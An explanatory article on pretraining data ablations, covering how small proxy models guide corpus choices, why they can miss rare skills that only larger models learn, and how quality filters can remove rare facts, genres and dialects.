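# Data effects that small-scale pretraining ablations fail to detect

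## What a small pretraining experiment measures and what it leaves out

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The text it learns from, called the corpus, now often contains trillions of tokens. Developers generally choose what goes into the corpus by running experiments called data ablations. They train small models on different versions of the corpus, compare the models' scores on standard tests, and adopt the version with the better scores. Each version, together with the models trained on it, is one arm of the ablation. The small models are called proxy models, and the large model for which the developers are choosing the data is called the target model.

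Developers can answer many questions about data correctly with ablations, which take little compute. But some effects of a data choice do not show up in these experiments because of how developers set them up.

### How developers build a corpus

Much of the text usually comes from the web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages going back to 2007. The team first extracted the text from the raw pages, leaving out menus and boilerplate. They then used a blocklist to remove adult sites, a classifier to keep only English pages, and a set of rules to discard repetitive or garbled documents, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Finally, they removed copies and near-copies, a step called deduplication, and applied further filters.

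Intuition can be wrong about the choices at every step. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once would raise scores. The procedure deleted up to 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, yet models trained on a sample of the result scored little better than models trained on text that still contained the duplicates. To find out why, the team trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it. The model trained on the removed text was better, and an inspection showed that the kept pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and raised scores to the level of models trained on RefinedWeb, a strong existing corpus.

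Running such comparisons at full size would be too expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors to produce a model with 32 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Pretraining, including its closing phases, took 47 of those days. The paper estimates the total cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. One ablation run for *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a method for selecting educational text, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. It took about 48 hours on eight H100s, which would cost less than $800 at the same rate.

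### One ablation, step by step

*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, gives the definition of a data ablation that most later work follows. Developers train one model on baseline data and another on data that reflects a single decision, called the intervention, while keeping architecture and training the same. Any difference in the models' scores should then come from the data.

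Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, carried out this procedure on an unusual scale. They took 25 corpora, which they call data recipes, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They repeated every combination with three seeds, a seed being a number that fixes a model's random starting values and the order in which it receives the text. This makes 1,050 models. One pair of recipes is enough to show how an ablation goes:

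1. The developers fix a question, for instance whether the corpus should contain computer code. One arm uses Dolma 1.7, a later version of the Dolma corpus. The other uses the same corpus without the code.
2. They choose one architecture and one set of training settings for both arms, say the DataDecide model with 150 million parameters.
3. They train each model on 15 billion tokens. Since the total is fixed, the model in the second arm receives more of everything else in place of the code. The experiment therefore measures a substitution, and the result depends on the replacement text as well as on the code.
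4. They test the two base models, that is, the models as they stand after pretraining and before any later training. DataDecide uses ten multiple-choice benchmarks on school science, general knowledge and common sense. For each question the testers compute how probable the model makes each possible answer as a continuation of the text, and they count the question as correct if the right answer comes out on top.
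5. They average the ten scores. The arm with the higher average wins, and its corpus goes forward to the target model.

In ordinary development the matter ends there, because nobody trains a second target model on the losing corpus. Magnusson and colleagues did train the largest size on all 25 recipes, with 1 billion parameters as their target, and could therefore check whether the small models had picked the right winner. They call the share of correct picks decision accuracy. For two recipes A and B, let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the mean scores of the target models and $\hat{y}_A$ and $\hat{y}_B$ the scores that the small models predict. Then

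$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } (y_A - y_B)(\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B) > 0}{\text{number of all pairs}}.$$

The product is positive when the small and large models agree on the winner and negative when they disagree. Coin-tossing would score about 0.5.

### How reliable the small models are

Ranking the 25 recipes with models of 150 million parameters gives the same order as the target models for about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs. Each small model takes roughly 2 per cent of the computation of a target model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, which are curves that project performance at a large size from several smaller sizes, but none of the eight variants they tried gave better decisions for the same computation.

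The average hides large differences between benchmarks. Small models predicted the ranking of corpora on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, nothing did better than chance except partly trained copies of the target model. Prediction also depends on how performance is measured. On two programming benchmarks, the small models failed almost every task, so their accuracy was useless for ranking corpora. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the models gave to the correct program, decision accuracy rose to about 80 per cent. The same change brought no improvement on two mathematics benchmarks.

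Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, also report a favourable result for small models. They trained models on ten data distributions and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text, on six test sets. They then compared how the losses of small proxy models and a 760-million-parameter model changed with the training data. Proxies of 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation, generally tracked the larger model closely. The smallest proxies, at 40 million parameters, still did so on four of the six test sets but did worse on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask for factual answers. On some tasks the proxies were informative even though they answered no better than at random, because their loss had changed while their number of correct answers had not.

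These findings justify the practice within the range they cover, but the largest models in the two studies have only about 1 billion parameters. Reflection AI's first open model has 501 billion, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its pretraining length as 23.8 trillion tokens. Small models rank corpora well for a model of 1 billion parameters, so they plausibly help at this larger scale too, but the two studies do not establish their error rate there.

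### When the ranking is wrong

In DataDecide, results from the 150-million-parameter models pointed to the wrong corpus in one pair out of five. Noise explains some of these errors. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores, and at 1 billion parameters the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points for some recipes. Scores also vary within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated the last 30 saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, and found a range of 1.7 points. If the scores for two corpora differ by less than that, the difference may be due to luck. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the variation within a run, and this signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with decision accuracy across benchmarks (0.79).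 Averaging over several saved copies, or dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, made the small experiments more reliable.

Poor tuning is harder to notice because it can produce a clear, repeatable result that is wrong. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to the rule that all arms must share the same training settings, because different corpora suit different settings and the team that trains the target model will tune them to whichever corpus it receives. They compared the public corpus DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using a 125-million-parameter model. DCLM did better at one common learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher, equally ordinary rate.

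They explain the reversal by considering a single training step. With learning rate $\eta$, training loss $\ell$ and loss on held-out validation text $\ell_{\text{val}}$, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell,$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term expresses how far a step that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. The second grows with the square of $\eta$, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and reverse the order of two corpora.

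They propose training the proxies at a very low learning rate, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, where the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each one. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and tuned models stayed below 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. At low rates, it exceeded 0.92 for all three families of proxy they tried. The standard-rate figure is better than it may look, since a rank correlation of 0.75 typically means that somewhat under 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order, much as in DataDecide. Still, the improvement at low rates suggests that a good part of the remaining error is avoidable.

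Wang and colleagues validated this remedy only for models of up to 1 billion parameters and only for training that passes over the text once. They report that at very low learning rates, the ranking mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. The method therefore improves comparisons only for what the validation text contains.

### Effects that the experiment cannot register

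When an ablation ranks two corpora wrongly, the error is in something the developers measured, and more seeds, better benchmarks or better tuning can correct it. An ablation can also rank the corpora correctly but miss a consequence of choosing one over the other, because none of its scores measure that consequence. Decision accuracy does not count these misses. Even if the small models in DataDecide had agreed with the large ones on all 300 pairs, this would have shown agreement only for base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

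An ablation can miss an effect because the model is too small, the run is too short, the effect appears only after later training, or nobody tests for it. These reasons can combine, and each needs a different fix.

Model size matters most clearly for skills that appear only above some threshold, but a small model may also learn different things from the same data. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method in which a model helps select its own training text. When a 1.1-billion-parameter model chose the tokens for a 7-billion-parameter one, the larger model reached an average accuracy of 37.2 per cent, compared with 32.3 with random selection and 43.8 when a model of its own size chose the tokens. The suggested explanation is that the smaller model discards as noise difficult text that the larger one could learn from. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*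 (2026) reports a reversal. A 35-million-parameter model did better after 36 passes over a Wikipedia-derived corpus than after 24, while an 80-million-parameter model did clearly better after 24. Running more seeds at the smaller size would probably have confirmed the wrong answer for the larger model. Sometimes, however, the problem is the measure rather than the model size. The programming benchmarks in DataDecide seemed to require larger models until a finer measure revealed the difference in small ones.

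Ablations also train on far fewer tokens than full pretraining runs. Dolma stopped its 1.2-billion-parameter ablation models at 150 billion tokens because finishing them was too expensive. Penedo and colleagues tested filters on about 28 billion tokens, or about 16 tokens per parameter, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model received about 170 tokens per parameter. Some ablations are longer. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each to test a single deduplication step. Even a run of that length uses only a small part of a large corpus, so a strict filter never leaves the model short of fresh text, though it might in a run of many trillions of tokens.

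The standard ablation does not include later training. A base model continues text, and developers turn it into an assistant through several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on example prompts with the desired answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers, one marked as better, and make answers like the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and training makes attempts that earn a high reward more probable. An attempt may earn a high reward, for example, when a program checks that its solution is correct.

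These stages are now substantial: Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 processors. A corpus may change how a model responds to these stages without changing its scores beforehand. Whether base-model scores predict scores after fine-tuning is therefore an empirical question, and some developers have begun to test for such effects. Ettinger and colleagues did so for midtraining, a short phase at the end of base-model training that uses selected data. They judged candidate mixtures by both the quality of the base model and how well it responded to post-training.

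The remaining reason small experiments miss an effect is that no benchmark tests for it. Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which small models score above chance, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs. These criteria are sensible for getting a reliable ranking, but they also narrow what the ranking measures. The eight benchmarks that passed cover common sense and school or university knowledge, and DataDecide uses the same eight and two more. None tests whether a model recites its training text, writes abuse, refuses a dangerous request or can write a program. A developer who relied on the average score alone could therefore drop the code from a corpus without noticing any harm to the model's programming ability. A small model may be adequate for detecting such an effect once somebody writes the test, and it need not be a new model. Magnusson and colleagues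 released the DataDecide models, with more than 30,000 saved checkpoints, so that others can run further evaluations without more pretraining.

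## Rare skills that only larger models learn

The text that teaches a particular skill may be a tiny part of a corpus. If a filter removes most of that text, a large model may not learn the skill. A small proxy model may show no change, because it would not have learned the skill from the unfiltered corpus either. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) explains why larger models learn rare skills that smaller ones miss. The paper did not test data filters, but its theory can be used to work out when an ablation would fail to detect the damage.

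One might expect a small model to catch up if it trained for longer. Huang and colleagues argue that it often cannot. They start from the standard formula for the loss of a model with $P$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$L(P, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to training runs. More data shrinks only the last term. A small model with unlimited data still has the $A/P^{\alpha}$ term, and if this exceeds the larger model's last two terms combined, the small model never reaches the larger model's loss. The larger model must then have learned to predict some part of the text that the smaller one never will, but the formula does not identify which part.

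### Which features a model keeps

Huang and colleagues studied a simplified model that they could solve exactly. The model learns many prediction tasks at once, and task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples. The answer to each task depends on several features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature. Learning feature $j$ lowers the loss on task $k$ by the feature's weight, $\lambda_{k,j}$. The model has room for $N$ features in total, where $N$ is its width.

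The utility of a feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by its weight in the task:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}.$$

Since the tasks share no features, learning one feature lowers the average loss by its utility, whatever else the model has learned. A model of width $N$ therefore reaches its lowest possible loss by keeping the $N$ features with the highest utility. The remaining loss is the sum of the other features' utilities.

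If a skill appears in one example in a thousand and its main feature has a weight of 0.5, the utility of that feature is 0.0005. A minor feature with a weight of only 0.001 has the same utility if its task makes up half of the examples. A narrow model may therefore learn fine details of common tasks while learning nothing about a rare one.

Complex tasks, whose weight is spread over many features, need more width. When Huang and colleagues made the rarer tasks more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which models learned the tasks, but utility still did. In their main experiment, with 32 tasks, the losses of the trained models matched the predictions, and training up to ten times longer brought no improvement. Even the small models could have learned any one of these tasks on its own, but they failed at the rare ones because they had to learn them alongside the common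 ones.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

During training, a small model does learn something from a rare example, but it then loses it. Huang and colleagues show this with a single neuron (one unit of the network) that can serve either a common task or a rare one. Let $\theta$ be the angle by which the neuron has turned away from the common task and towards the rare one. If a rare example turns it to a small angle $\theta_0$ and $G$ examples of the common task follow, the angle shrinks to about

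$$\theta_G \approx (1 - 2\eta)^G\, \theta_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, 100 common examples leave about 13 per cent of the original angle, so the next rare example has to start almost from the beginning.

A wider model avoids this cycle because it can learn nearly all the features of the common tasks, after which training on those tasks barely changes it. The update from a task shrinks as the model's error on that task falls. If $\delta$ is the total remaining loss on the common tasks, the size of their combined update is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. Once these updates are weak, the model can build up a rare skill from one example to the next. A narrow model always has common features left to learn, so updates from the common tasks keep overwriting the rare skill.

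Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then put enough examples into one batch to restore its overall frequency. Narrow models learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next. Wide models retained more and improved over training.

### When an ablation would miss the loss of a skill

In the theory, a model learns a rare feature once its width $N$ is large enough that the $N$th most useful common feature has no more utility than the rare one. Suppose the $n$th common feature has utility $1/n^2$ and the rare feature has utility $10^{-4}$. Since $1/100^2 = 10^{-4}$, models with a width of at least 100 learn the rare feature.

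Now suppose a filter removes three quarters of the documents that teach the skill. The skill's utility falls to $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, or $1/200^2$, so the threshold rises to width 200. Models of width 50 learn the skill in neither the filtered nor the unfiltered arm, and models of width 400 learn it in both, so comparing the arms at either width shows no difference. At width 150, only the model in the unfiltered arm learns the skill.

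If the target model has a width of 400, this filter does no harm. A stricter filter that removes 99 per cent of the documents would raise the threshold to 1,000, and the target would lose the skill. Proxies of width 50 would give the same result for both filters:

| Width of the model | Unfiltered corpus | Three quarters removed | 99 per cent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | not learned | not learned | not learned |
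| 150 | learned | not learned | not learned |
| 400 | learned | learned | not learned |

The example illustrates the theorem and is not a measurement of any real corpus. It also leaves out the fact that removing documents makes everything else slightly more frequent. Even at width 150, developers would need to test the skill itself, because the two models' average loss on text like the unfiltered corpus would differ by less than 1 per cent.

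### The experiment with language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained models with the OLMo architecture in five nominal sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma 1.7. A natural skill can take many forms, which makes it hard to count how often it occurs in a corpus, so they invented two tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain.

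Each task used 100 random tokens, and each token was assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, an example consisted of two of these tokens and a third that showed whether the first number was smaller than the second, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" stood for true. In the modular addition task, the third token represented the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible examples. Half of them went into the corpus and the rest served as a test, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the rule. Across runs, the frequency of the examples ranged from $7.8 \times 10^{-3}$ down to $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$.

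The larger models could learn the tasks from far fewer appearances in the training data than the smaller ones needed. Only larger models that saw modular addition often enough could solve the test sums. Each model also learned more frequent tasks first, including two natural tasks from the corpus. One of these was completing "it has increased from" one number "to" with a larger number.

A further test kept the total number of comparison examples constant and changed only their timing. One run received one example in every batch, while others received 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples at a time, once every 10, 20, 50 or 100 batches respectively. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps led to a higher loss on the task. Forgetting between batches can explain this result, since every run saw the same number of examples.

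Huang and colleagues also measured interference directly, using gradients, which give the direction in which a batch of text pushes the parameters. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured how closely each gradient matched the direction that would improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary text scored almost exactly 0 on average, so it did not disturb the skill. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.09, which means that ordinary text pushed the same neurons back and forth along the direction of the task. This supports the proposed mechanism, though it comes from only three models and one task.

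Using the same learning-rate schedule for all five models may weaken the comparison between sizes, because small models are harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the models came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Poor settings may therefore explain some of the failures of the smallest OLMo models, but they would not explain why the timing of the examples mattered.

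Huang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not study larger models or unusually long training, and in the language models they varied only the frequency of the tasks, because the complexity of a natural task is difficult to define. They chose frequencies similar to those of skills that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, so extremely rare or common tasks may behave differently. They also regard interference as only one reason why size helps, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example.

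### Facts that a model learns only above a threshold

Similar thresholds appear when models learn facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with generated biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A fact counted as learned if the model correctly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

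When biographies made up a fixed share of the training text, small models learned almost none of the facts, but above a certain model size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. Raising the share had a similar effect at a fixed model size. A 70-million-parameter model got less than 1 per cent of the facts right when biographies made up 25 per cent of the text, but 58 per cent right when they made up 45 per cent. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, the same model still scored near zero after sixteen times the usual training, which included each biography about 3,000 times.

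The explanation resembles the one based on utility. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by spending that capacity where each additional unit brings the greatest reduction. As long as web text offers a better return, the model spends nothing on the biographies. Gu and colleagues show that the lowest frequency at which a model of size $M$ learns a fact should follow

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha + 1}},$$

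where $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss on web text falls with model size. Their loss curve predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the threshold they measured had an exponent of 1.15. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

A small ablation could favour a data filter that harms the target model. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mix that included 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none of them at any share of the mix that left its general ability intact. When they removed half of the biographies at random, accuracy over the whole set rose to 37 per cent because each remaining biography appeared more often. In theory, a model large enough to learn the whole set would learn only half of the facts after the same removal.

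The biographies are far more uniform than real text, and most of the runs used a single seed. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in a mixed source such as Wikipedia, where each kind of fact may have its own threshold. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, since the pattern persisted when they varied the batch size and learning rate. Existing models also provide some evidence. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects. However, page views, the measure of popularity, are only a rough substitute for how often a fact occurs in the training text, and the slope relating popularity to model size differed between families. The next section discusses whether quality filters remove such facts in practice.

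### The dispute over emergent abilities

The idea that some skills appear only in large models became prominent in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short arithmetic problems, scores stayed near zero until models reached 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family and 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family.

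A negative result from a smaller model can be misleading. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change to the architecture.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps in larger models' abilities come from the way researchers score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. A test that accepts only complete answers therefore shows a sudden jump where the underlying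 skill grew gradually. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, the improvement became smooth and predictable.

Wei and colleagues studied six tasks on which performance appeared to jump as models grew. They found that the probability of the correct answer rose with model size among the small models, while their scores stayed near chance. They did not think the scoring method explained all such jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that could be partly right.

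Later work supports both sides to some extent. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one corpus and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered broad exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du, Zeng and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the models had become better at the task.

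Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. If a skill appears only below a certain loss, a small model may therefore learn it with enough training, if it is large enough to reach that loss. This relationship held for models trained on the same corpus, so developers cannot use it to compare the arms of a data ablation, which use different training data.

Other jumps also remain under finer measurement. Gu and colleagues found their jump in validation loss as well as in accuracy. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that models with too few layers cannot solve, whichever metric researchers use. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random seed split into a successful and an unsuccessful group, even on a continuous measure. An ablation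 with one run per arm could therefore show a large effect or none by chance.

The evidence no longer supports a single explanation for all the jumps. Strict scoring of long answers explains some of them, and those disappear under a finer measure. The thresholds for invented biographies, the exam questions and tasks that require a minimum number of layers remain.

### What a small ablation can still detect

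If both arms of an ablation score at chance on a skill, the result does not show how the filter affects that skill in the target model. Developers can first try a finer measure, as Magnusson and colleagues did for programming. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses similar measures for reasoning. If the finer measure is also flat, the small models have probably not learned the skill, and a better test will not help.

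Adding more text that uses the rare skill to both arms might help a small-scale ablation detect the filter's effect, because in both theories a higher frequency can make up for a smaller model. In the example above, quadrupling the skill's frequency in both arms would raise its utility to $4 \times 10^{-4}$ in the unfiltered arm and $10^{-4}$ in the filtered one. Models of width 50 would then learn it only from the unfiltered corpus, and the ablation would detect the effect. To find out whether the target model loses the skill at the original frequency, developers would still have to train models of several sizes and estimate how the threshold changes with size. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tried this on a filter.

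Developers can measure how many relevant documents a filter removes by counting them before and after, which takes much less compute than training models. To judge whether enough remain, they still need to know how many the target model requires to learn the skill. They also have to decide beforehand which rare skills to look for.

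## Quality filters and the loss of rare facts and unusual styles

Developers filter web pages for quality with simple rules and with classifiers that keep pages resembling a chosen standard of good text. Classifiers usually raise the average benchmark score, so they do well in ablations. But they can also remove much of a genre, topic or writing style, and the average may not reflect the loss.

These filters can remove nearly all of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured how much survives the pipeline behind the DCLM corpus. Rule-based filters left 13 per cent of the original tokens, and deduplication and a classifier then reduced this to 2.1 per cent.

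### How a classifier scores a document

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers choose a small reference set of good text and take a random sample of the web pages they want to filter.
2. They convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its wording and content.
3. They train a classifier to tell the reference documents from the web pages.
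4. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to come from the reference set.
5. The developers keep the top-scoring fraction.

GPT-3's quality filter used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as its reference set. Newer filters often use teaching material instead. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists example instructions with answers, educational texts and textbook-style passages written by language models.

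If the classifier were perfect, the score of a document $x$ would be

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 20 per cent of the reference set and 2 per cent of the web. Their score is about 0.91. Poems that make up 1 per cent of both score 0.5, and chatty recipes that make up 0.1 per cent of the reference set and 2 per cent of the web score about 0.05. A cutoff of 0.8 removes all the poems and recipes, however well written they are. Real classifiers also separate documents within a genre, but they still measure resemblance to the reference set and not quality as such.

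Strict filtering can even make a model worse at predicting the reference text. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with several reference sets. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC Easy, but the loss on the reference set first fell and then rose, except when ARC Easy was itself the reference. With two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the reference text than no filter at all.

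When one reference set was divided into ten parts by score, the loss on the top tenth kept falling as the filter became stricter, but the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. This happens because the filter keeps web pages that resemble the most distinctive part of the reference set, so the model sees less of anything that resembles ordinary web text.

### Whose writing filters remove

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after controlling for length and pronoun use. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points.

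The scores agreed poorly with other standards of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the score much better than the examiners' grade did.

Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also had higher scores. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-point increase, and all the school and area characteristics together explained about 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

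In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They tested ten quality and language filters and found that some quality classifiers filtered largely by topic. Under a GPT-3-style classifier, keeping only the top tenth of all pages retained 27 per cent of news and media pages. Removing the bottom tenth removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

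Nearly all the filters that Lucy and colleagues studied removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even within the same topic, although the researchers had predicted that filters would favour organisations' edited prose. Filters therefore do not always put informal writing at a disadvantage.

Dialects may be more vulnerable to filtering. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. It also cites earlier evidence that the blocklist for C4, a filtered web corpus, disproportionately removed the dialect. Blocklists and quality classifiers work differently, so this evidence does not show how classifiers affect it.

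Lucy et al. and Gururangan et al. scored documents but did not train language models on the filtered text, so their work does not show how much a model loses from filtering.

### How an average hides a loss

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources. Each version changed one aspect of the data: its age, its sources, or the strictness of a quality or toxicity filter. Judging by the training settings, each model trained on about 185 billion tokens.

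Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models before the main tests, which most ablations don't do. For question answering, they fine-tuned every model on the Natural Questions dataset and then tested it on 27 datasets grouped by subject.

The quality filter was the one Google used for PaLM and GLaM, with Wikipedia, books and selected websites as the reference set. The following table gives the results on C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

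| Share of text kept | Average of all questions | Questions based on books |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 91 per cent | +2.5 | −2.2 |
| 84 per cent | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| 73 per cent | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| 46 per cent | +0.7 | −6.7 |

A developer who looked only at the average would adopt any of these filters, starting with the lightest. The book category contains just one dataset, NarrativeQA. If all 27 datasets count equally, a fall of 6.7 on one of them lowers the average by only about 0.25, which small gains elsewhere easily offset.

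Longpre and colleagues found the result puzzling because the filter gives books high scores. Nait Saada and colleagues' findings suggest a possible explanation, though nobody has tested it. Stories that people post on the web may resemble ordinary web pages more than they resemble the reference set, so a strict filter would remove them.

The loss may also be partly noise, since Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. In their experiments on the Pile, removing social text, about 1 per cent of the corpus, raised the book score by 2.6, and removing books raised it by 1.0, so changes of 2 to 4 could be chance. The fall of 6.7 is harder to attribute to chance, and all four filtered models scored below the baseline. They were all compared with the same baseline model, so an unusually good baseline run could have produced the whole pattern. This is less likely because a fifth model,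 trained without the text rated highest for quality, beat that baseline by 2.1 on the book questions.

The question-answering average also did not show that the quality-filtered models produced toxic text more often, by 7 to 11 per cent on a combined measure. Toxicity filters reduced toxic output but had a drawback that a later section describes.

Quality filtering has long been popular for its results on common-sense benchmarks. But in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), models trained on web text chosen by the DCLM classifier were significantly worse at predicting code than models trained on web text chosen for variety. The likely reason is that the classifier gives too much weight to prose for reading comprehension and selects too few documents with code.

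Developers often judge a filter by a single summary number. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for example, trained 1-billion-parameter models and used their average rank across benchmarks as the final measure.

### Rare facts

A filter can also reduce the number of documents that mention a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much this number matters by comparing it with models' answers to thousands of quiz questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents in several corpora that mention both Dante and Florence.

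The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 relevant pretraining documents to more than 55 per cent on those with about 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the model's lower accuracy on rare facts was not simply due to harder questions. The document counts are approximate, because in a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, about 60 per cent contained relevant information and only 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question.

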